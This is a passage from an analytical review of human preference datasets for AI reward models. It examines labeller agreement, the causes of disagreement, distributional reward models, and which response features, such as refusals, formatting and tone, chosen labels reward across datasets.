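A comparison of two training sets is more informative. The Tulu mixture consists of 270,000 judgements by GPT-4o, and the Skywork mixture of 80,000 pairs from existing preference datasets. With the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the base, training on Tulu gave 75.4% on factual accuracy and 76.2% on staying on topic, while training on Skywork gave 62.5% and 92.3%. A model trained on both scored 74.3% and 90.7%, nearly matching the better result on each measure. If the two sets reflected opposed priorities, its scores should have been closer to the middle. The sets look more like they capture different parts of a shared notion of quality than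 like they express conflicting values.

However, Malik and colleagues chose test items with defensible right answers. They made the safety section conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do, and they avoided labels based purely on preference because these are subjective. Their results therefore support the shared-quality reading for pairs where it was already most plausible, and contain little evidence about conflict pairs.

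Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, object that reward-model benchmarks generally assume one universal preference. They wrote prompts for which only one answer is suitable, and which answer that is depends on what the user wants. The best of 24 reward models picked the suitable answer 49.27% of the time. This is a poor result, but it isn't necessarily evidence against a shared notion of quality, because each prompt still has an answer that careful readers would agree on. The models seem to have learned a default ordering that they fail to adjust to the person asking.

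### How much of helpfulness is correctness?

If labellers reward mainly correctness, their labels are much less likely to reflect one particular value judgement, because people with different priorities mostly agree that a false answer is worse than a true one. The strongest published figure linking correctness to helpfulness comes from HelpSteer2, whose labellers rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness had a correlation of 0.943, so correctness accounts for 89% of the variance in helpfulness. The correlation was 0.85 in the original HelpSteer, whose answers came from a weaker model. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that once nearly every answer is coherent, factual accuracy decides which one is more useful.

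Over 95% of the prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and the researchers had filtered out programming questions. This makes the high correlation more impressive, because it does not come from a dataset full of problems with numerical answers.

The 0.943 correlation between helpfulness and correctness is probably inflated, because the same people rated both attributes and someone who likes an answer may mark it up on everything. Agreement between two labellers was 0.79 for each attribute, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a published score averages three labellers, standard formulas put its reliability at about 0.92. Two attributes measured that reliably, with unrelated errors, could not correlate above roughly 0.92 even if they were the same thing. The observed correlation exceeds that limit, so the errors in the two ratings probably overlap, as they would if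 a labeller's overall impression of an answer affected its correctness score. Correctness may still dominate helpfulness, but the 89% is likely to be an overestimate.

HelpSteer2 also has few cases that could distinguish between the two readings. Its instructions told labellers to flag unsafe content, and harmlessness was not among the five attributes. Correctness and helpfulness can be strongly linked on everyday questions even if people seriously disagree about what to tell someone who asks how to pick a lock.

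### Checkable and open-ended tasks

If labels track a shared notion of quality, annotators should agree most where an answer can be right or wrong. The HelpSteer2 ratings partly support this. Agreement was 0.79 for correctness, 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for complexity. It was also only 0.43 for coherence, but nearly all the answers were coherent, and agreement scores fall when ratings vary little.

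It is less clear whether agreement differs between subject areas. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of 40,476 human comparisons, 54% of the items are science, programming or non-English tasks labelled by specialists, and the rest are general requests. Overall agreement was 0.89, and the paper reports high agreement in every subset, so labellers evidently weren't just guessing on general requests.

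However, this statistic weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so it counts small disagreements very little. If one labeller thinks answer A is slightly better and another thinks answer B is slightly better, the statistic treats them as nearly agreeing, but they would produce opposite labels in a binarized dataset. Labellers could therefore disagree about which answer is better in many close pairs, even with a score of 0.89.

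Judges can also get a question wrong when it has a definite answer. RewardBench 2 includes requests such as answering without the letter "u", which a short program can check. The benchmark's top model got only 66.3% of those right, compared with 98.4% of the items about staying on topic. Low agreement between two reward models on a checkable task may therefore mean that both are bad at checking.

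### Preferences that people can't put into words

Labellers can also agree on which answer is better without agreeing on why. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, had a language model extract the criteria from written feedback that over 7,000 people had given on HelpSteer3 answers. This yielded about 1.2 million criteria, most commonly forms of clarity, accuracy or relevance. The researchers then kept only those that every labeller of an answer had raised in similar terms, which left about 100,000. The 92% drop is not a disagreement rate, because one labeller may complain that a program lacks comments and another that it has a bug, and both may prefer the same alternative.

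Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried on a much larger scale to separate what people prefer from what anyone can write down about it. They gathered 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements that people had made for their own purposes, such as upvoting a story, merging a code change or giving a paper a prize. The data cover 42 prediction tasks in mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. None of these judgements is a chosen label from a preference dataset, so the study applies to such labels only by analogy.

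For each task they built three predictors of the outcome:

- The verifiable predictor uses only computer programs, for example one that counts how many software tests a change repairs.
- The articulable predictor adds criteria in plain language, such as "every inference warranted", which a language model applies to each text.
- The full predictor is a language model trained directly on the texts and outcomes, with the criterion scores as additional input.

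The full predictor's gain over the articulable one is the part of the preference that the written criteria missed. The researchers call this an articulability gap and associate it with tacit knowledge, meaning standards that a community shares but struggles to state. They searched for criteria with four methods and estimated how much undiscovered criteria could still add.

The measure is the chance that a predictor ranks a random successful text above a random unsuccessful one, so guessing would score 0.5. On upvotes for short stories, the articulable predictor scored 0.665 and the full predictor 0.792. The criteria therefore captured (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or 57%, of the predictable preference.

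By the study's summary figures, the share was at least 85% in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, although the gap in individual coding tasks was as large as 28%. The share ranged from 61 to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. The programs alone captured between 13 and 80%. Jokes were fairly easy to describe, as criteria such as misdirection captured about 85% of the predictable votes.

These numbers support the shared-quality reading in one respect. A model can predict a crowd's verdict on texts it has never seen, and it does so better than any list of criteria. The crowd must therefore have some regular standard that its members don't fully state, and a labeller who can't explain a choice may still be applying it.

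People may not choose answers mainly for correctness. On a mathematics question-and-answer site, checks of correctness hardly predicted which answer the questioner accepted, scoring at most 0.55, while criteria about clear and complete argument scored about 0.65. Wang, Zeng and colleagues had remarked that the most upvoted answer on such a site tends to be the most correct. Both could be true if most posted answers are correct, because people would then choose between them on clarity. Informal proofs are also hard to check by program, so the low score for correctness may reflect weak checks.

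Individual fields don't have a single standard either. In academia, the criteria that predict citations and those that predict prizes had a rank correlation of only 0.47. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a community's unstated shared standards from differences between individual judges, because for nearly all tasks they have only the combined verdict. A predictor of upvotes learns what most voters liked, and it would look the same whether the minority had made mistakes or had different taste.

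### Two ways to reach 73%

Combining verdicts hides this distinction, and even individual verdicts may not show it. Two labellers who each independently misread one true ordering in 16% of pairs would agree on about 73% of pairs (0.84² + 0.16²), as noted for Skywork and UltraFeedback's labels.

Now suppose nobody ever makes a mistake. In 46% of pairs everyone prefers the same answer, and in the other 54% the population splits evenly because people weigh the criteria differently. Two random labellers agree on all of the first group and half of the second:

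0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73.

The agreement rate is the same in both worlds, even though labellers in the first never disagree about value and labellers in the second disagree only about value. Adding a third labeller doesn't help tell the worlds apart. When three people make a two-way choice, either all three pairs of labellers agree or exactly one pair does, so the pairwise agreement rate determines how often all three agree, whatever causes the disagreement. Distinguishing the two worlds requires more than three labellers for each pair of responses.

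| Labellers per pair | Unanimous if everyone errs 16% of the time | Unanimous if 46% of pairs are clear and the rest split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 42% | 49% |
| 10 | 17% | 46% |

Even with ten labellers per pair, a pattern like the right-hand column would show only that some pairs are clear and others are not. Labellers might really disagree on the unclear pairs, or they might all be guessing because the responses are nearly tied. Asking the same people again would help, because labellers who guess on the unclear pairs would match their own earlier choices on only 73% of all pairs, the same rate at which they agree with other labellers. Identifying the causes of real disagreements takes evidence of this kind, which agreement rates between labellers alone can't provide.

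Published agreement rates are also often calculated after some ratings have been filtered out. In HelpSteer2, agreement on helpfulness began at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the researchers clarified the guidelines, removed labellers who often disagreed with others and kept only the three most similar ratings for each answer. It reached 0.791 when they dropped items whose ratings still differed widely. Altogether, they removed about half of the ratings.

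Keeping only the three most similar ratings can greatly raise measured agreement. If five people flip coins to choose between two answers, at least three must match, so the three most similar verdicts will always be unanimous. The effect is weaker in HelpSteer2, which uses a five-point scale and added extra labellers only when the first three differed widely. Some of the improvement surely came from the clearer guidelines. But Wang, Dong and colleagues note that differences can stem from inherent subjectivity, and their filter removed such differences along with the mistakes. The final 0.791 measures agreement among the labels they kept, while the initial 0.465 is closer to how much their labellers agreed at first.

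### Could a shared bias produce the agreement?

Another weakness of the first calculation above is that the common ordering need not be one of quality. Two judges who each pick the longer answer in 84% of pairs, and whose choices are otherwise independent, also agree on 73% of pairs. An equally strong shared preference for headings, bullet points or a confident tone would produce the same agreement.

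Shared origins can also make automated judges agree. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and GPT-4o labelled the Tulu mixture, and other developers reuse such datasets in new ones. In part of RewardBench 2, an answer counted as factually accurate only if two language models agreed. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour answers from the language model they were built on. Agreement between related reward models is therefore weaker evidence of a shared notion of quality than agreement between unrelated ones.

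A common origin can't fully explain the agreement between GPT-4's labels and human ones. People labelled HH-RLHF and OpenAI's summaries before GPT-4 was released, so its output can't have influenced them. GPT-4 was also trained on human feedback and may have learned these labellers' preferences, but if so, what it learned was general enough to apply to several groups of labellers.

Length is easier to test, and much of the signal remains after controlling for it. In HelpSteer2, answer length had a correlation of only 0.08 with helpfulness, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. That figure pools answers to different prompts, so it could miss a preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt. RM-Bench is a more direct test because it varies the length and style of answers but scores reward models on whether they prefer the correct one. Wang, Zeng and colleagues reported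 a score of 86.2% on it in September 2025. Across the 17 reward models in the *RewardBench 2* study, RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.94 with success at predicting Arena votes. Models that were less misled by style also tended to predict human choices better, though differences in general ability may partly explain this.

The most recent figure comes from the short stories, where Spangher and colleagues identified around 70 features that predicted upvotes without reflecting the quality of the writing. Across their tasks, such features included length, topic and time of posting. Removing the features identified for the stories lowered the full predictor's score from 0.79 to about 0.74, and the researchers estimate that removing every such feature would lower it to 0.73. In either case, the predictor keeps roughly four-fifths of its advantage over the chance level of 0.5.

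Superficial features explain only a minority of what a model can predict about upvotes on stories. They could affect chosen labels more, because a paid labeller working through a long batch has more reason than a fiction reader to rely on appearances. Controlling for these features can also remove legitimate preferences. Someone who asks for a detailed explanation has a good reason to prefer the longer answer, and a correction that treats length as a bias discards that preference.

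## When labellers disagree, is the cause values, taste or error?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual labellers' verdicts for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets previously published only with merged verdicts, and sorted the disagreements by cause. They conclude that most disagreements come from labellers' individual preferences rather than mistakes. But most of the disagreements they found concern length, layout or what the user meant, and relatively few concern morals.

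### How often labellers split

Four people judged each of MultiPref's roughly 10,000 pairs of answers. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two had a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two were ordinary crowdworkers. Each labeller declared a tie or marked one answer as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five labellers per pair scored each answer for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues subtracted one answer's score from the other's to get a preference, and counted a difference of one point as slight and anything larger as significant.

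Zhang and colleagues call preferences diverging when labellers chose different answers and at least one of them held more than a slight preference. This happened in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some labellers significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa (0 is chance), was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's makers used the same measure and published 0.791 for helpfulness, about twice the 0.389 that Zhang and colleagues found. The newer figure is lower partly because it includes pairs that the makers had dropped for high disagreement, and partly because a preference calculated from two scores contains the errors of both.

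As with the agreement rates discussed earlier, random errors around a shared ordering could produce these figures without any difference in values.

### What the disagreements were about

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement (unweighted kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

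| Cause of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself and the other waits for commands | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Numbered points or headings in a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
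| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat at different technical levels | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | Acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | A garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| One answer refuses, the other complies | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | A question that assumes Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
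| Errors in an answer | An unsuitable algorithm for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

The four rows on refusals probably describe the same cases twice, once by the reason for refusing and once by how many answers were refusals, so they should not be added together.

Safety accounts for 16% of the disagreements in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2, mostly because their prompts differ. MultiPref includes requests from Anthropic's harmlessness data, while HelpSteer2's prompts come almost entirely from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Safety disagreements make up only about 6% of all MultiPref pairs. If the estimates rest on the 50 coded pairs, as the mostly even-numbered percentages suggest, safety's true share of disagreements could be anywhere from 8 to 29% in MultiPref and as high as 7% in HelpSteer2.

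Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an unclear request influenced over 75% of disagreements. This is good evidence against treating every dissenting vote as an error, but weaker evidence that these factors caused the votes. Two answers nearly always differ in length, so a coder looking for a reason will often find one, even if one of the labellers guessed. Coding agreed pairs in the same way would show whether big differences in length are more common when people disagree, but both of the study's samples contain only pairs that labellers disagreed on.

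The row for errors covers false or broken answers whose faults some labellers missed or didn't mind. It includes labellers' mistakes only when they missed such a fault. The taxonomy has no category for labellers who clicked the wrong box or had no opinion.

### Is a taste for brevity a value?

The necklace pair is a conflict pair in the formal sense. The long answer is more thorough and the short one is quicker to use, so the choice between them depends on how much weight each quality gets. A developer who merges the votes applies one weighting to everybody, just as with helpfulness and safety. If values are defined this broadly, the value-resolution reading applies to most of the disagreements in both datasets.

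However, people who like short answers don't usually mind if other users get long ones, whereas someone who thinks a model should never explain how to hit a dog objects no matter who asks. A user who dislikes an answer's length can also ask for another answer, but that wouldn't protect the dog. These are good reasons to call a preference for brevity a taste, and to keep "value" for views about how a model should treat everyone. Under this narrower definition, value conflicts explain a minority of the disagreements in MultiPref and hardly any in HelpSteer2.

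They are not always easy to tell apart. Warnings and caveats make an answer longer, so a labeller who picks the shorter reply to a medical question may be rejecting its caution, but a coder could reasonably attribute the choice to verbosity. Some of the 38% may therefore be disagreements about how much a model should protect its users.

Labellers can also disagree because a task is underspecified. Those who disagree about the database server may both want to give the user what the user asked for, and disagree only about what that was. The user could settle this by briefly clarifying the request. One response in the pair is better, but the labellers lack the information to identify it. This is close to the shared-quality reading, even though more care would not bring the labellers to agree.

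### How reward models treat contested pairs

Merging votes turns a 3–1 split and a unanimous verdict into the same label. To see what this does, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on both merged and individual verdicts, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. On HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict merged scores put the two answers this far apart on average:

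| How the labellers voted | Average gap between predicted scores |
|---|---|
| No one rejected the majority's choice | 1.57 |
| Diverging preferences | 1.22 |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| Most labellers called it a tie | 0.86 |

The gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses was 78% as large on contested pairs as on agreed ones, and 85% as large where people felt strongly on both sides. Reinforcement learning with such a model would reward the winning style in a contested pair nearly as much as one that labellers agreed on.

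The researchers also tested whether reward models could identify contested pairs. They measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. For an ordinary reward model, they treated a small gap between the two answers' scores as a prediction of disagreement. A Bradley–Terry model reached 0.458 when trained on MultiPref's merged labels and 0.438 when trained on every individual vote, both slightly worse than guessing. Part of the problem is that a model that gives each answer a single score can't distinguish a pair everyone finds equal from one that sharply divides people.

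A distributional reward model can separate them, because it predicts how much opinions about an answer will vary as well as its average score. In the version that Zhang and colleagues propose, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the difference between answers A and B follows a normal distribution with

mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B,

where ρ allows for labellers judging similar answers alike. A difference within 0.5 of zero means a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 a slight preference, and anything larger a significant one. Training adjusts the predicted shares of these verdicts towards the labellers' actual votes.

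Suppose two pairs of responses both have a mean difference of 0.5 in favour of A, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first pair and 2 for the second. For the first pair, the model predicts that about 2% of labellers will significantly prefer A and almost none will significantly prefer B. For the second, it predicts 31% and 16%. An ordinary reward model could give both pairs the same gap.

This model reached an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref, 0.16 higher than the Bradley–Terry model trained on merged labels. On HelpSteer2, a variant that predicts the spread of labellers' scores reached 0.648, again about 0.16 above the best ordinary model. The first model also predicted individual choices as well as before, with 66.4% accuracy compared with 66.3%. It is still a weak detector, since it would put a random contested pair and a random agreed pair in the wrong order almost four times in ten.

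If errors were equally likely on every pair, the text would contain no information about which pairs people would disagree on, and no model could predict disagreement with a score above 0.5. Some of the disagreement must therefore depend on the content of the answers. This rules out only the simplest kind of noise, because labellers may make more mistakes when a text is long or difficult.

AI judges are just as decisive. With a standard judging prompt from Chatbot Arena, a language model picked a winner in 73.8% of contested MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. In contested pairs where one answer complied with a request from the harmlessness data and the other refused, the complying answer won 68% of the time and lost 18%. An AI labeller would therefore tend to favour compliance in these disputes, and its label would not show that people had disagreed.

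### Verdicts with no settled preference behind them

The ten causes apply only if labellers had a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues describe three ways this can be false, and give a test for each that a genuine preference should pass.

| Type of response | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Absent preference, or non-attitude | The labeller has no view but answers to be cooperative | Repeat the item later and see whether the answer changes |
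| Constructed preference | The labeller forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Reword the item without changing its meaning |
| Artefact of the question | The labeller misunderstands the task or takes a shortcut | Reverse the order of the answers, or check for high ratings of obvious failures |

The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question again months later. Research on constructed preferences has found that people may choose one option in a direct comparison but score the other higher. MultiPref's labellers compare responses directly, while HelpSteer2's preferences are derived from scores, so the same person could in principle produce opposite labels under the two methods.

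Ghafouri and colleagues applied their categories to 44 cases in PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings, in which someone scored the same exchange at least 15 points apart on separate occasions. They classified 25 as absent preferences, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One participant gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Another gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the question, which suggests careless reading.

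The researchers classed all 18 cases about greetings and similar small talk as absent preferences, but none of the four on ethical or political subjects. This pattern results partly from their method, since they used the type of content to judge whether anyone could plausibly have a preference. Four cases are also far too few to show how people judge moral questions, and the sample leaves out everyone who answered consistently.

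They also report that removing the less consistent labellers changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. But here they measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied across different requests on the same theme, compared with random groupings of that person's ratings. Someone who carefully separates mild from serious requests about weapons could therefore look inconsistent. The less consistent labellers were also more permissive, as noted earlier, so the filter may have favoured one view of harm while appearing only to improve data quality.

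Asking labellers for reasons may not settle whether they had a preference. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare AI answers and then explain their choices. In 200 trials, Wu secretly presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen, and participants didn't notice the swap in 91% of these. One participant, who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate" although it was wrong.

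The experiment mainly shows that a fluent reason given afterwards is poor evidence of what decided the choice. Failing to notice a swap doesn't show that the original choice was arbitrary, because participants could no longer see both answers and had little reason to suspect a swap. Some of their explanations also drew on the answer they had really chosen. Wu also found that reversing 10% of labels at random lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 of a percentage point, so good accuracy doesn't prove that the labels were sound.

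### How labellers read

Labellers' reading behaviour gives some evidence that doesn't rely on self-report. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, so that labellers had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Three people judged each pair, and their agreement was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance.

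Labellers often stopped before the end of an answer, especially the one they rejected. This could mean that they missed important information, or that a bad answer was obvious early on. Labellers who disagreed with each other read 57% of the words, about the same as the 58% read by those who agreed. They read about 7% more slowly and were more likely to go back and forth between the answers. If carelessness were the main cause of disagreement, they would probably have read less and faster.

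Going back and forth suggests hesitation. We might expect a labeller with firm priorities to decide quickly, even if another labeller has the opposite priorities, so this result fits near-ties and constructed preferences better than a clash of settled values. But the differences are small, and difficult texts could both slow people down and divide them. The study also left out the harmlessness data, where firm moral views would matter most. Rereading wasn't always a sign of doubt either, since labellers who agreed were more likely to have reread something, and people most often reread the answer they went on to choose.

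### Asking the same person twice

Having labellers judge the same pair more than once can reveal stable differences between them, even when their choices vary. If all labellers had the same chance of choosing A, they would agree with themselves no more often than with others. Suppose instead that half have an 80% chance of choosing A and the other half an 80% chance of choosing B. Each labeller repeats their own choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but two labellers drawn at random agree only 50% of the time. The gap between these rates shows how much labellers differ.

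*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) contains one of the few direct measurements of how often people repeat their own preference judgements. Participants took questions they had once asked ChatGPT and compared answers that used personal information about them with answers that didn't. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, and they preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called that answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

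These participants knew what they had meant by their own questions, so unclear requests are unlikely to explain the changes. Some of the other 24 comparisons may have ended in "about the same" rather than a reversal, which would make the instability less serious. Since each person judged their own pairs, the study can't show whether they agreed with themselves more than with others.

A related task suggests that people can be consistent in their own judgements while disagreeing with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), labellers rated how similar two answers were. Their agreement on similarity of meaning was only 0.329, where 1 would be perfect, but they gave stable ratings when they saw a pair again after a long delay with the answers in reverse order. This pattern would be expected if each labeller consistently applied a different standard,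 though they were judging similarity rather than preference.

The missing experiment would have several people judge the same conflict pairs twice, at least a few days apart, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. If people were consistent in their own choices but often disagreed with each other, that would be strong evidence that they weren't guessing. It would not show whether they disagreed because of values, tastes or a misreading that someone makes every time.

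MultiPref's separate verdicts on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness could help show why labellers disagree. If two labellers agree that answer A is more helpful and answer B less harmful but choose different winners, they probably weigh the two qualities differently. If they disagree about which answer is more harmful, they judge harm differently, and changing the weights would not resolve that disagreement.

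## Which features of a response do chosen labels reward in different datasets?

Most preference datasets don't record labellers' reasons, so researchers have looked for features, such as a joke or a refusal, that are more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones. They have found that some datasets reward features that others penalise. The labels may record different values, but labellers with the same values could also produce opposite patterns if they were judging answers to different kinds of request.

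### Early audits

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) sorted the text of preference datasets by the human values it expressed. The team drew seven categories from journals of philosophy, ethics and science studies, and five researchers applied them to 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF. They classified about 37% of the texts as information seeking, 31% as wisdom and knowledge, and only 3% as justice and rights. The team then trained a classifier on these annotations and ran it on all of HH-RLHF, on WebGPT and on Alpaca GPT-4, a collection of instructions with answers. Wisdom and knowledge was the most common category in all three, at 34%, 78% and 67% respectively.

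These figures mostly describe what people asked about. A question about which branch of the US military is largest counts as wisdom and knowledge, whichever answer the labeller picked. In HH-RLHF the category made up 33.84% of chosen texts and 33.71% of rejected ones. This close match is unsurprising because both texts in a pair start with the same conversation, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens of each, about 100 words. In longer conversations it probably never reached the point where the answers differ. For WebGPT, Obi and colleagues used only the first answer to each question, whether or not the labeller had preferred it. Their audit shows that HH-RLHF contains few conversations about rights, which limits what a model can learn about them from this data, but it can't show which values decided the labels.

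Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, compared the two answers directly. Their method reverses Constitutional AI by deriving principles from labels. A language model reads each pair with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group and tests how often each remaining principle predicts the labeller's choice. The most accurate principles become the dataset's "constitution".

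Findeis and colleagues also used these tests to look for biases. A principle favouring neutrality over information matched the chosen label 58.0% of the time in PRISM but only 40.8% in Chatbot Arena. It applied to 46% of PRISM's pairs and 10% of Chatbot Arena's, so the two groups of labellers were probably reacting to quite different conversations. Numbered lists and overly long answers were chosen more often than chance in both datasets. The researchers warn that several constitutions may fit the same labels equally well, and that the labellers need not have followed any of them.

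### Learning the features from the data

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) first find how the answers in a dataset usually differ, without looking at the labels, and then check which of these differences predict the labellers' choices. They do this instead of asking a model to guess why a labeller chose an answer.

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting answer B's list from answer A's gives a representation of how they differ.
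2. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, learns to reconstruct that difference from 32 features. On average only four of them can be active for a pair, which pushes each feature towards a specific meaning. A positive value means that A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.
3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in a short phrase. A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs. If its judgements don't correlate significantly with the feature's values, the researchers discard the feature.
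4. A logistic regression estimates how far each remaining feature predicts the label:

Pr(A is chosen) = σ(α + β × z + γ × ℓ),

where z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, α is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The coefficient β shows how strongly the feature predicts the choice between answers of equal length. Without the term for length, a feature like "gives detailed explanations" would get credit for a general preference for long answers.

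To make β easier to interpret, Movva and colleagues convert it into the difference in A's win rate between pairs in which A has the feature and pairs in which B has it. If the order of the answers makes no difference, an effect of −31 points for refusing therefore means that the refusing answer wins about 34.5% of the time and the other answer 65.5%. It doesn't mean that refusing cuts an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 19%.

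The researchers tested how well the features together predict labels, and compared the result with that of a reward model fine-tuned on the same dataset. They measured both by AUC (called AUROC earlier), on which guessing scores 0.5. The last column gives the features' margin above 0.5 as a share of the reward model's margin.

| Dataset | Features | Reward model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
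| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

On average, a few describable features account for roughly two-thirds of what a reward model can predict about chosen labels. In LMArena they account for nearly all of it, although the reward model does worse there than on any other dataset. They explain little about the labels in HH-RLHF, so any account of what its labellers wanted is much less complete.

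Some labellers in Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about personal values and everyday topics, wrote down why they chose an answer. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 of these explanations with the features active in the same pair of answers. At least one active feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. The high match rate for inactive features suggests the matching was fairly lenient.

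The researchers also compared the ten strongest features from each of five datasets with ten principles that Inverse Constitutional AI, an older method, produced for the same dataset. Of the 50 features, 43 significantly predicted labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. Inverse Constitutional AI missed the preference for unsafe answers in LMArena. But when the researchers entered both lists for PKU-SafeRLHF into the same regression, eight principles remained significant and only four features did.

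### What a dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure, which depend on how the answers in each pair differ, from those its labellers express. If the two answers in every pair are equally secular, the labels can't show whether the labellers would have preferred a more religious one.

Labellers for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations guided by their values, but the answers they compared varied in different ways. PRISM's makers took answers from 21 models, and these differ mainly in tone, style and whether the model engages with the question at all. Community Alignment's makers had a single model write four answers reflecting diverse values, and these are similar in style but differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. None of the 31 features that the researchers could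 describe in Community Alignment concerns refusals. Its labellers may have strong views about when a model should refuse, but they had little opportunity to express them.

### What the labels reward

Across the datasets, labellers consistently prefer direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. In Community Alignment, concrete suggestions raise the win rate by 36 points, and narrative prose lowers it by 48 points compared with lists. In PRISM, an informative answer has a 44-point advantage over a refusal or a brief acknowledgement. These effects are among the largest in the study. The preference for direct answers fits well with the view that chosen labels measure general quality, but the preference for lists may be only a shared taste.

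Most other features are specific to one dataset, and some point in opposite directions.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Effect on win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 |
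| Tulu | Fulfils a request that violates content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Reddit | Replies with a joke or one-liner | +3 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The datasets conflict most over refusals. LMArena's voters tend to vote against them, while the labels in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF favour them when the request is harmful. PRISM's labellers penalise a model both for declining to take a position and for being too sure of one, so they seem to want engagement with some balance.

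Each dataset has its own set of features, which makes the rows hard to compare. Movva and colleagues therefore picked 12 general features, took 10,000 pairs of answers from each of five datasets, and had GPT-5 mini mark which answer in each pair showed more of each feature. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone raised it considerably in LMArena but had the largest negative effect of any feature in PRISM. A critical stance that stressed harms raised it on Reddit and lowered it in Community Alignment.

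The differences in tone are easy to overinterpret. A 3-point effect means a joking answer on Reddit wins only about 51.5% of the time. The same person might also enjoy a joke in a Reddit thread but dislike it from an assistant that is supposed to answer their question.

### Two sets of instructions in HH-RLHF

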